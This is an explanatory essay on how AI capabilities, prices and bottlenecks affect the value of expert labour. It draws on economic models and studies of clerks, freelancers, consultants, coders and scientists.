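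Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have been four months behind on average on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. Barry found that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October 2026 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

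The gap also seems to depend on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, so a short gap on a public test may exaggerate how close a cheap model is to the leading ones on real work. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial that is consistent with this, in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

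Still, a gap of three to ten months is very short compared with the time a person needs to learn a profession, and it already affects prices. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens. These prices were the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In Moonshot's own tests, its model performed about as well as Opus 5.5.

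The AI newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which the cost of a task drops enormously once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Customers who need the very best model keep paying more for it, but the premium moves to new skills as those that were impressive last year become cheap.

### When the price stays high

The first AI models to reach a new level of skill can be extremely expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because newer models are bigger and reason for longer. They cite OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 a task on the ARC-AGI puzzles in its most expensive setting. Many adults can solve those puzzles in a few minutes, so a skill that is common among people can still be expensive for a machine. But such prices may fall quickly.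 If the $3,000 fell at the initial rate that Roodman and Bye measured, it would be about $40 a year later.

Cheaper computing makes little difference once checking accounts for most of the cost. In the expert-task example, cutting the cost of an attempt from $2 to 15 cents would lower the cost of an accepted result only from $53 to $50, while halving the cost of checking would lower it to $28. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a widening gap between the cost of automating work, which falls quickly, and the cost of verifying it. Verification is expensive when it takes a long time to find out whether a result was right, or when only scarce experts can judge it. In the second case, the rarity of the human skill still affects the price of the machine's work, because the employer has to pay one of the few people who have that skill. The paper predicts that many companies will respond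 by using unverified work and accepting hidden risks.

Computing capacity can also run short. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an earlier model, on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it was short of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the weights by the end of that month, which would let other companies run the model on their own computers. That would make more of the world's existing chips available for the model, but it wouldn't add new ones. When chips are scarce, their owners can raise prices or favour the customers who pay most per hour of computing. That again makes expensive skilled work more attractive to automate than cheap simple work.

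A model can lower the market price of a skill only if customers can use the model. Some models go to a restricted group first. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners about two weeks before the public could use it. Developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released, and Raschka notes that private models may have reached the same scores earlier than the public ones. A company that keeps its best model to itself could sell the finished work instead of access, and charge nearly as much as a human expert until a competitor offered the same work for less.

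## What happens to workers whose rare skill a machine acquires

When a machine acquires a skill that a job requires, the people in that job may earn more or less, depending largely on which tasks the machine leaves them. If it takes over the easy parts, they can spend more time on the hard ones, which few other people can do. But if it takes over the hardest part, many more people can do the rest, so the workers have to compete with newcomers as well as with the machine.

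### Expertise as a wage premium and a barrier

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models this process. It ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by the expertise they need. A worker with expertise *e* can do task *t* only if *e* ≥ *t*, so anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. Each job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do. Every bundle includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that nearly any adult can do without training. Machines take over the easiest expert tasks first, then progressively harder ones.

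Expertise raises pay by limiting who can do a job. Suppose workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a job's hardest task requires 0.6, so 40% of workers can do the job. Half of its tasks are generic, and the other half are spread between 0 and 0.6. As machines advance to just below 0.6, they take over almost half of the job, but newcomers still need the same expertise to enter. Pay rises because each worker produces more, and the model assumes that customers will buy the extra output without the price falling too far. When machines reach 0.6, everyone qualifies, newcomers enter, and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. In this model, a long period of rising pay doesn't show that a job is safe.

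### Measuring expertise from words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise behind thousands of tasks. They reasoned that people use specialised words mainly when ordinary ones would take too long. Expert words are therefore rare, and they make the subject easy to guess. "Elasticity", for example, usually appears in texts about economics, while "pernicious" is rare but could appear in almost any subject. They scored words using a frequency guide based on American school and college reading, in which "luminance" is about 1,000 times rarer than "color". A task's expertise is the average score of the words in its official description.

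An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure of expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and much of the difference remained after adjusting for education. But the measure works less well for some jobs. Executives, for example, get implausibly low scores because official descriptions of their work contain vague phrases like "improve efficiency".

Autor and Thompson then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks 303 US occupations had lost, kept or gained. They related these changes to pay and employment between 1980 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's expertise was associated with a pay increase of about 18% relative to other occupations. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% lower employment. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks tended to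 gain both pay and workers.

These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. To test for causation, Autor and Thompson used the fact that computers mostly replaced routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. They calculated how the expertise required in each occupation would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Because this prediction uses only the job's 1977 tasks, later events in the occupation can't have influenced it. Relative pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had required more expertise than the rest of the job, and rose where they had required less.

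The evidence on employment is weaker. The causal test showed a clear effect only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations, including telephone operators, in which employment had collapsed. Those four contradict the model's assumption that some part of every job always remains for people.

### Two kinds of clerk

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost many routine tasks to computers, with opposite results. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problems that require specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and kept simpler ones such as counting, stocking and weighing. The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation.

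| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: number employed | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The rise in accounting clerks' pay was measured only among those who still had the job in 2018, when there were half a million fewer of them. The clerks' combined hourly earnings (employment multiplied by hourly pay) fell by about 5%. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may also have fallen because each clerk could do more and employers didn't need more bookkeeping.

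Lower barriers to entry probably don't explain all the growth in inventory clerks. If lower pay were the only reason employers hired more of them, each 1% cut in pay would have had to raise employment by about 7%. Businesses probably also had much more stock to handle.

Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Drivers' knowledge of local streets used to set them apart, but satellite navigation gave everyone the same knowledge. According to Thompson, wages then fell and many more people became drivers. Ride-hailing apps also made it easier to enter the trade, so navigation was probably not the only cause.

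### When a machine takes the hardest task first

The assumption that whoever can do a hard task can do every easier one holds fairly well for people, because human skills are positively correlated, but poorly for AI. A model that proves theorems but miscounts mugs could take over the hardest task in a job and leave easier ones to people. Autor and Thompson note that their general framework allows machines to take over tasks in any order, although in the version they solve, machines take over tasks from easy to hard.

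The order makes a big difference to workers. Suppose a job has generic tasks and three expert tasks, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on the scale, and the workforce is again spread evenly along it.

| Tasks the machine does | Hardest task left for people | Share of workers who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| all three | generic | 100% |

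If the machine starts with the easy tasks, the experts' pay rises until the machine can do the task at 0.9, and then their pay collapses. If it starts with the hardest task, the number of qualified people immediately grows fivefold, and the experts lose their advantage without a period of rising pay. But their pay doesn't have to fall to the unskilled level, because half the workforce still can't do the task at 0.5. To predict how far pay will fall, we therefore need to know how much expertise the second-hardest task requires.

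The experts can also move to other demanding jobs they qualify for, which would push down pay there. People with less expertise can't compete with them in the same way, so the experts' losses can spread to less expert workers.

The need to check the machine's work can preserve the barrier. If only an expert can tell whether the machine has done the 0.9 task correctly, the job still requires that level of expertise, even if the expert spends much less time on it. If a computer can check the result, as it can for a formal proof, the barrier disappears and there is less reason to keep paying experts.

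### Winners and losers in the same job

A single scale of expertise is too simple for people as well. A brilliant researcher may be a poor teacher, so if AI took over research, the best researchers might not be the best at the rest of a professor's job. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) therefore gives each worker a separate skill level for each kind of task. When a machine takes over one task in a job, workers spend more time on the others.

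Suppose a clerk's job consists equally of processing records and dealing with customers, and output is the square root of the product of the two skills. One clerk has a skill of 9 with records and 4 with customers, and the other has the reverse. Both produce 6, so they earn the same. If a machine takes over the records, each clerk's contribution depends on their skill with customers, which is 4 for the first and 9 for the second. The second clerk is now more than twice as valuable to the employer, although both had the same job and were equally exposed to AI.

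To estimate real workers' skills, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 categories and used the job histories and wages in a long-running US survey. A worker's pay in jobs with different mixes of tasks suggests which tasks they do well. They then simulated what would happen if language models automated the tasks most exposed to them, which mainly involve processing information.

In the simulation, office workers who specialised in processing information left their jobs and lost pay, while those who were better at coordination or dealing with customers stayed and gained. The people who gained the most moved into office jobs from other work. They had previously avoided these jobs because they were bad at the tasks that AI now did.

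Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, mostly because different people now held the jobs. The clerk figures may also partly reflect such a change, since Autor and Thompson couldn't firmly separate changes in individuals' pay from changes in who did the work. Freund and Mann's results are model estimates of how equally exposed workers could fare differently, not measurements of how their wages have changed.

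### Genius on demand

Some people's rare skill is answering questions that nobody has answered before. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model what happens to these people when AI can supply that skill in unlimited quantities. They place all the questions in a field on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. A question's distance from that answer is *d*.

Routine workers extrapolate from what is known, so their answers get less reliable with distance and are useless beyond a distance *q*. Geniuses work out exact answers, but the effort grows with the square of the distance. The value of each kind of answer is

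routine worker: 1 − *d*/*q*, or zero if *d* is greater than *q*

human genius: 1 − η*d*²

AI genius: 1 − η_AI*d*²

η and η_AI measure how quickly the cost of finding an answer rises for people and for AI. Agrawal and colleagues assume that η_AI is at least as large as η, so AI is never better than a human genius. For example, suppose *q* is 0.3, η is 1 and η_AI is 2.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
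|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Before AI, a manager with few geniuses would send them to questions at a distance of about 0.3, where routine workers are no use but a genius can still answer with little effort. In the short run after AI arrives, the manager leaves routine workers where they are and moves human geniuses to the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is greatest (0.25 at a distance of 0.5, but only 0.01 at 0.1). AI answers the rest of the geniuses' old questions, along with many that nobody had time for.

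In the long run, the manager reassigns everyone, and AI replaces all the routine workers if η_AI is no more than 1/*q*². That limit is about 11 in the example, so AI could replace every routine worker even if its cost of finding new answers were about 11 times a human genius's. If η_AI were above that limit, routine workers would keep only the hardest of their old questions.

This forecast is bleak for ordinary knowledge workers, but it depends on AI and people finding the same questions hard. Counting mugs is very close to what everyone knows, yet AI models sometimes get it wrong. If AI's mistakes don't depend on how far a question is from what people know, people could keep the work of answering some questions they find easy. The model behind the forecast also leaves out wages and the price of computing.

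The forecast for human geniuses is probably too optimistic, at least in mathematics. They keep the most distant questions only under the assumption that AI is never better than they are. If η_AI fell below η, AI would be better at every distance except zero, and its lead would be greatest on the most distant questions. With unlimited AI, the manager would then have no reason to use human geniuses. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't take people's lead on the most distant mathematical questions for granted.

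### Whether AI can work without people

The economist Luis Garicano argues that cheap AI doesn't necessarily make people redundant. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), he asks what becomes scarce once AI is everywhere. The answer depends on whether there is enough computing power for all the valuable problems and whether AI can solve a problem without human involvement.

| Situation | What is scarce | What happens to workers |
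|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power for all the problems | computing power | people keep their value because their work saves computing |
| Plenty of computing power, and AI can work alone | problems | people who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| Plenty of computing power, but every problem needs a person | people's time | everyone works, and pay becomes more equal |

Expertise would still raise pay in the third situation, but by less than before, because a very capable and nearly free AI would supply most of the knowledge. So people with rare skills could lose much of their advantage even if no one lost their job.

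Garicano also argues that the supply of problems isn't fixed. Someone has to turn a vague need into a clear task, provide the data and check the result. If AI's answer to a task is worth 0.8 on average and preparing the task costs 0.5, firms profit from preparing more tasks until they run short of computing power. The price of computing then settles at the difference, 0.3, and people's time keeps its value. If preparing a task costs 0.9, firms stop creating new ones, and AI that can work alone takes over the existing ones.

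In Garicano's example, radiologists were in greater demand and better paid than ever in 2025, eight years after AI models began to beat them on some benchmarks. Hospitals still needed a person to handle unusual cases and take responsibility. Moonshot's shortage of computing power in July 2026 suggests that the first situation still applied in at least part of the market.

Garicano's model, like Autor and Thompson's, ranks knowledge on one scale. But someone who knows less than an AI about most things may know more about a few, and that knowledge may be enough to keep them in a job.

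### What clients pay for

Experiments give some reason to expect the premium for skill to shrink. Nielsen's *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity* collects several in which AI helped the weakest performers most. In the study of management consultants that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier", AI improved the work of the bottom half by 43% and of the top half by 17%, on tasks that suited it. An AI assistant raised the productivity of inexperienced customer support agents by 35% but hardly helped the most experienced. The consulting study assigned AI access at random, so it is good evidence that AI caused the change in performance, but it doesn't show how clients or employers responded.

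In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) looked for that response in 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get: self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. To find how much each kind contributed, they fitted a model to each of the 16 possible combinations and averaged the effect of adding that kind.

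They then compared fields before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A field's exposure is the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less, at the same quality. Translation was the most exposed field and photography one of the least. Contracts in the most exposed fields fell by 7.0% relative to those in unexposed fields. The three kinds of information about skill together contributed 7.8% less than before, while price contributed 1.1% more.

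The 7.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. As Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge, the four contributions must add up to predicted demand, so a 7% fall in demand lowers their total by about 7%. A profile also reveals the freelancer's field. If clients need fewer translators, the word "translator" will predict fewer contracts, even if clients choose between translators the same way as before.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles got more contracts than those with weak ones. That lead then shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the year to March 2026. Demand also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheap ones, by 7.9% in the final year, though over the whole period the shift was small enough that it could be due to chance.

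These results support a causal effect of AI if exposed and unexposed fields would have changed in the same way without it. The contributions of the three kinds of skill information followed similar paths before ChatGPT, which makes this assumption more plausible, but other events after 2022 could have affected translators and photographers differently. Siddiq and Zhang also can't tell whether anyone's pay fell, because they saw each freelancer's posted rate only once, in March 2026.

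*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of whom used generative AI, suggests how pay might fall. It concludes that when clients have the same tools, they base the price on the faster time. A freelancer who charges $10 an hour and cuts a ten-hour job to four hours can keep charging $100 only while the client doesn't know the job takes less time. Once the client knows, the price may drop to $40, and the freelancer then needs two and a half times as many jobs to earn the same.

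### Where demand has moved

AI has not reduced demand for all freelance work. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. Postings for video and animation, for which people used ChatGPT relatively little, gained about a third relative to the overall market.

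In 43 of 63 fields, demand moved as we would expect if people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT. Fields with relatively heavy ChatGPT use lost share, and those with light use gained it. The other 20 fields moved the opposite way, so other factors also matter. Chin and colleagues present these patterns as descriptive, not as proof that ChatGPT caused the changes.

Clients also pay more for some work that involves AI. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related projects had budgets about 52% larger than other projects in the same field and month, though this may be partly because clients with large projects are more likely to ask for AI skills. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that freelancers doing AI work earned over 40% more an hour than others. According to Upwork's Kelly Monahan, the growth in earnings from AI work went mainly to people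 who already had experience in their field. This fits the idea that AI makes some expertise more valuable, but experienced people might have earned more even without AI.

Businesses seem to be spending less on freelance marketplaces. *AI's first substitution*, from Ramp, reports that these sites' share of company spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. These figures start a year before ChatGPT's release, so we can't attribute the whole fall to AI.

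### Employees so far

For employees, hiring has changed more than pay. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) summarises research in which young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell sharply relative to older workers', while experienced workers' employment was broadly stable and wages changed little. Employers can stop recruiting beginners without cutting anyone's salary, so when a skill loses value, people trying to enter the profession may be affected long before average pay falls.

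This pattern looks more like what happened to accounting clerks than what happened to inventory clerks. If AI is taking over the simpler work that beginners used to do, Autor and Thompson's model predicts fewer workers and higher pay for those who remain. Employment has fallen among young workers, but pay hasn't clearly risen.

Freelancers fit the model less well. In the fields most exposed to AI, the number of contracts fell along with the premium for skill. Under the model, if AI were taking over the expert part of the work, employment should grow as the premium shrinks, because more people could do the rest. A likely reason for the difference is that many freelance contracts cover only one task, such as translating a document. When a machine can do that task, there may be no work left for experts or newcomers.

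## Why strong performance on tasks may not replace a whole job

An AI system can do most of the tasks in a job well, and the employer may still need a person. The tasks that the system can't do limit how much the employer gains from the rest. The employer may also not know which of the system's results are wrong, so someone has to check them. Most jobs combine many tasks, though a freelance translation contract may consist of only one.

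### How much a faster step speeds up the whole

Suppose a piece of work takes ten hours and AI makes half of it ten times faster. That half now takes 30 minutes, but the other half still takes five hours, so the whole job takes 5.5 hours and is only 1.8 times faster. In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster,

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large *k* gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 when half the work is unchanged. The unchanged half is a bottleneck, a step that limits the output of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

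*s* can be surprisingly small. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a motor factory where a robot took over soldering cables from a human operator. The production stage that included soldering could then handle 81% to 99% more motors. But that stage had taken only about a tenth of the 53 minutes needed to make a motor, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%.

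*s* is also a share of working time, which can differ greatly from the share of cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automated reviews inside organisations, points out that success on routine cases doesn't show how much work remains in the exceptions. Suppose an office handles 80 routine claims that take half an hour each and 20 unusual ones that take three hours each. If AI does all the routine claims instantly, it has automated 80% of the cases but only 40% of the hours, so the office works about 1.7 times as fast, not five times as fast.

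The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the time saved on one is available for the others. When different people do different steps, the gain can be zero. If a laboratory can test eight ideas a week, and AI doubles the number its scientists propose from 10 to 20, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog grows by 12 a week instead of two.

### Weak links in the economy

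Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They treat tasks as weak links: every task is essential, so an unlimited amount of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1, and the lower σ is, the more the scarcest tasks hold back output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, total output is multiplied by

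(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the result is the same upper limit as in the speed-up formula. The table shows how much US output would rise in two cases.

| σ | All the work of software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive work (assumed to be a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely productive machines in all cognitive work would raise output by less than 20%. This seems very little, partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed. In it, the people whose tasks the machines take over don't move to the remaining tasks, where they would raise output further. The result also depends heavily on σ, as the table shows.

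Jones and Tonetti's simulations over time do let people move. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated in each period since 1950. They call this measurement "heroic", so the dates are very uncertain.

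### When the remaining task makes a worker more valuable

A bottleneck hurts the employer but can benefit the person who works at it. The standard model of bottlenecks comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory*, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer defines a worker's quality at a task as the share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker has done it. These qualities multiply across tasks, so the product keeps 90% of its maximum value after ten tasks at 0.99 but only 60% after ten at 0.95.

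In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas calls this the focus effect and explains that output can rise even if the machine does its tasks somewhat worse than the worker did.

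For example, a worker might spend ten hours a week on each of four tasks. Ten hours on a task produces a quality of 1, and quality rises in proportion to time. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it starts at 1. If a machine takes over two of the tasks at a quality of 0.8, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the other two and reach a quality of 2. Output then rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2, or 2.56. It would be lower than at the start only if the machine's quality were below 0.5.

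Now suppose the machine can do any of the four tasks, and the employer keeps the worker for just one. The worker then spends all 40 hours on that task and reaches a quality of 4.

| Machine's quality at each task | Output with the worker on one task | Output of the machine alone | Worker's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 172 | 150 | 21 |
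| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker's contribution grows at first as the machine improves, because good work on the last task adds value to a much better product. It peaks when the machine's quality is 3, then falls to zero as the machine catches up with what the worker can do with full attention. So workers gain from being the bottleneck while the machine is good at everything else but clearly worse than they are at the remaining task. Their pay rises only if few other people can do that task and customers want the extra output.

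The example exaggerates the gain, since doubling the time spent rarely doubles the quality. A worker may also take the saved time as leisure, as the economist Seth Benzell points out in a podcast with Andrey Fradkin (*The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*).

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers will lose their jobs. These measures typically add up the tasks AI could do, as if the tasks were independent. In the O-ring model, automating one task changes how much the employer gains from automating the next, so the employer may do best to automate several together or none.

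Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job affects the employer's incentive to automate them. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task. If that task is the only one left for people, the employer can save the whole wage bill, but if 19 others remain, the employer still needs the workers. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants, whose work AI can already help with in many ways. A reader of the article concluded that employers may make little effort to replace people with complex jobs until only one task remains, then replace them all at once.

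### Not knowing where the machine fails

Even a machine that could attempt every step of a job might not replace the worker if nobody could tell when it was wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as a problem of information. The model arranges tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and the correct answer to each task is a number. The answers drift up and down at random along the line, and the variance of the difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore usually have similar answers, but even a small step along the line can change the answer.

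The AI model has the correct answers at points scattered at random along this line. For any task in between, it draws a straight line between the nearest known answer on each side and reads off an estimate. If those known points are at distances *a* and *b* from the task, the expected squared error is

error = *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. Its average across a gap is a sixth of the gap's length, so a gap of length 8 has an average error of 1.33 and a maximum of 2, while a gap of length 2 has an average of 0.33 and a maximum of 0.5. A user who can't see the known points can't tell whether a task is in a short gap or in the middle of a long one.

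Users also encounter more error than the average gap suggests. Gans compares the line to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. When the known points are scattered completely at random, the average gap and average error that users experience are exactly twice the simple averages. Doubling the number of known points halves the average error but leaves this ratio unchanged, so errors remain as unevenly spread as before.

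This doubling applies only if a benchmark gives every gap equal weight, for instance by asking one question per topic regardless of how much work each topic covers. A benchmark that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would show the true average. Users also don't choose tasks evenly along the line. AI models tend to do better on tasks that are common in their training text, so if people mostly ask for common things, they may meet less error than they would if they chose evenly.

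Gans then compares a user who must rely on either all of the AI's answers or none with a user who can see how reliable each answer is. A perfect answer is worth 1, doing without AI is worth 0, and the value of an answer falls in proportion to its error. The ratio *R* is the largest error at which an answer is still worth using, divided by the average error. The figures in the table follow from Gans's formulas.

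| *R* | Average value of relying on every answer | Average value when the user can see reliability | Share of tasks given to AI when the user can see reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

When mistakes matter a lot (*R* = 0.5), a user who can't tell which tasks the AI does reliably should avoid using it, while a user who can tell benefits from using it on about a third of them. When mistakes matter less or the AI is more accurate (*R* = 2), knowing where it is reliable adds little. An employer for whom mistakes matter a lot therefore has good reason to keep someone who knows where the AI fails, even if that person does few of the tasks.

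In practice, users have imperfect knowledge of a model's reliability. They learn about it from experience, and Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. Developers can help by having the model report its uncertainty or pass doubtful cases to a person. They can also work on the widest gaps in the model's knowledge. As the model improves, this becomes more valuable relative to adding knowledge everywhere.

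### The consulting experiment of 2023

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment that shows what can happen when skilled people can't tell where AI fails. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it.

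In a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, about half the consultants developed a new shoe, in 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work. The other half advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

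| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: persuasiveness and coherence (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI also worked about 25% faster. On the brand case, they were faster but more often wrong, yet graders who didn't know the right answer found their advice more persuasive, even when it was wrong. A manager who judged the advice by how well it read would have preferred the less accurate group. Training seemed to make accuracy worse, although the difference between the AI groups with and without training could be due to chance.

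The experiment included only one task chosen to be too hard for the AI, so it can't show how common such tasks are. It also tested a model from April 2023, so we can't assume that current models would miss the clues in the interviews. The published version includes what it calls a replication, in which shoe-design specialists graded the shoe answers again and found even larger gains from AI. This is evidence that the original graders were fair, but the replication didn't include new consultants or a newer model.

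Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that the weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% on the shoe tasks and the stronger half by 11%. Both gains are smaller than those reported in early accounts of the study.

### More code and more untested ideas

In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary. Downloads also didn't rise as much as coding activity.

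The speed-up formula gives a rough estimate of coding's share of the work. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases rose 1.3-fold, coding would have been about 36% of the work of producing a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing. But the 2.8 comes from the 180% increase in activity, which is the top of a range, and more activity isn't the same as faster work, since AI may lead programmers to write code that adds little. The flat downloads suggest another limit, since people's interest in new software may not grow just because there is more of it.

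*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence against the idea that AI merely produces more bad code. It is weaker evidence about the firm's final output, because developers told to double a count can split their work into smaller changes.

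In science, the delay seems to have moved to testing. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. We would expect this if AI sped up reading and proposing ideas more than laboratory work. A longer list of hypotheses may still be useful if scientists can choose better ones to test. The survey recorded scientists' impressions, so it can't show whether they made more discoveries.

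### Complete projects

Tests of complete projects come closer to measuring whether AI can replace a worker. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (April 2026) reported that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The best-known such test is the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt whole freelance projects and people judge whether a client would accept the result.

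That failure rate and the survey by Mertens and colleagues, in which experienced workers found 60% of AI answers to single workplace tasks at least minimally sufficient, could both be right. If a project needed six parts, each with an independent 60% chance of being acceptable, all six would be acceptable only about 5% of the time. A freelancer may also have to work with several files and programs, which the survey's self-contained requests left out.

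The April figure predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it doesn't measure what the best models can do now. If models became 90% reliable at each of the six parts, the success rate for the whole project would rise from 5% to 53%. The score on complete projects can therefore stay low while models improve a lot on the parts, then rise suddenly.

When Epoch AI tried AI models on its own work, the newer ones did best on well-defined tasks. This leaves open how much of the work of defining a task still needs a person.

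### How the bottlenecks could disappear

Critics of these arguments doubt that the bottlenecks will last, because general models are also improving at many of the missing steps. This raises *s* in the speed-up formula, and the gains get much larger as *s* approaches 100%.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
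| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

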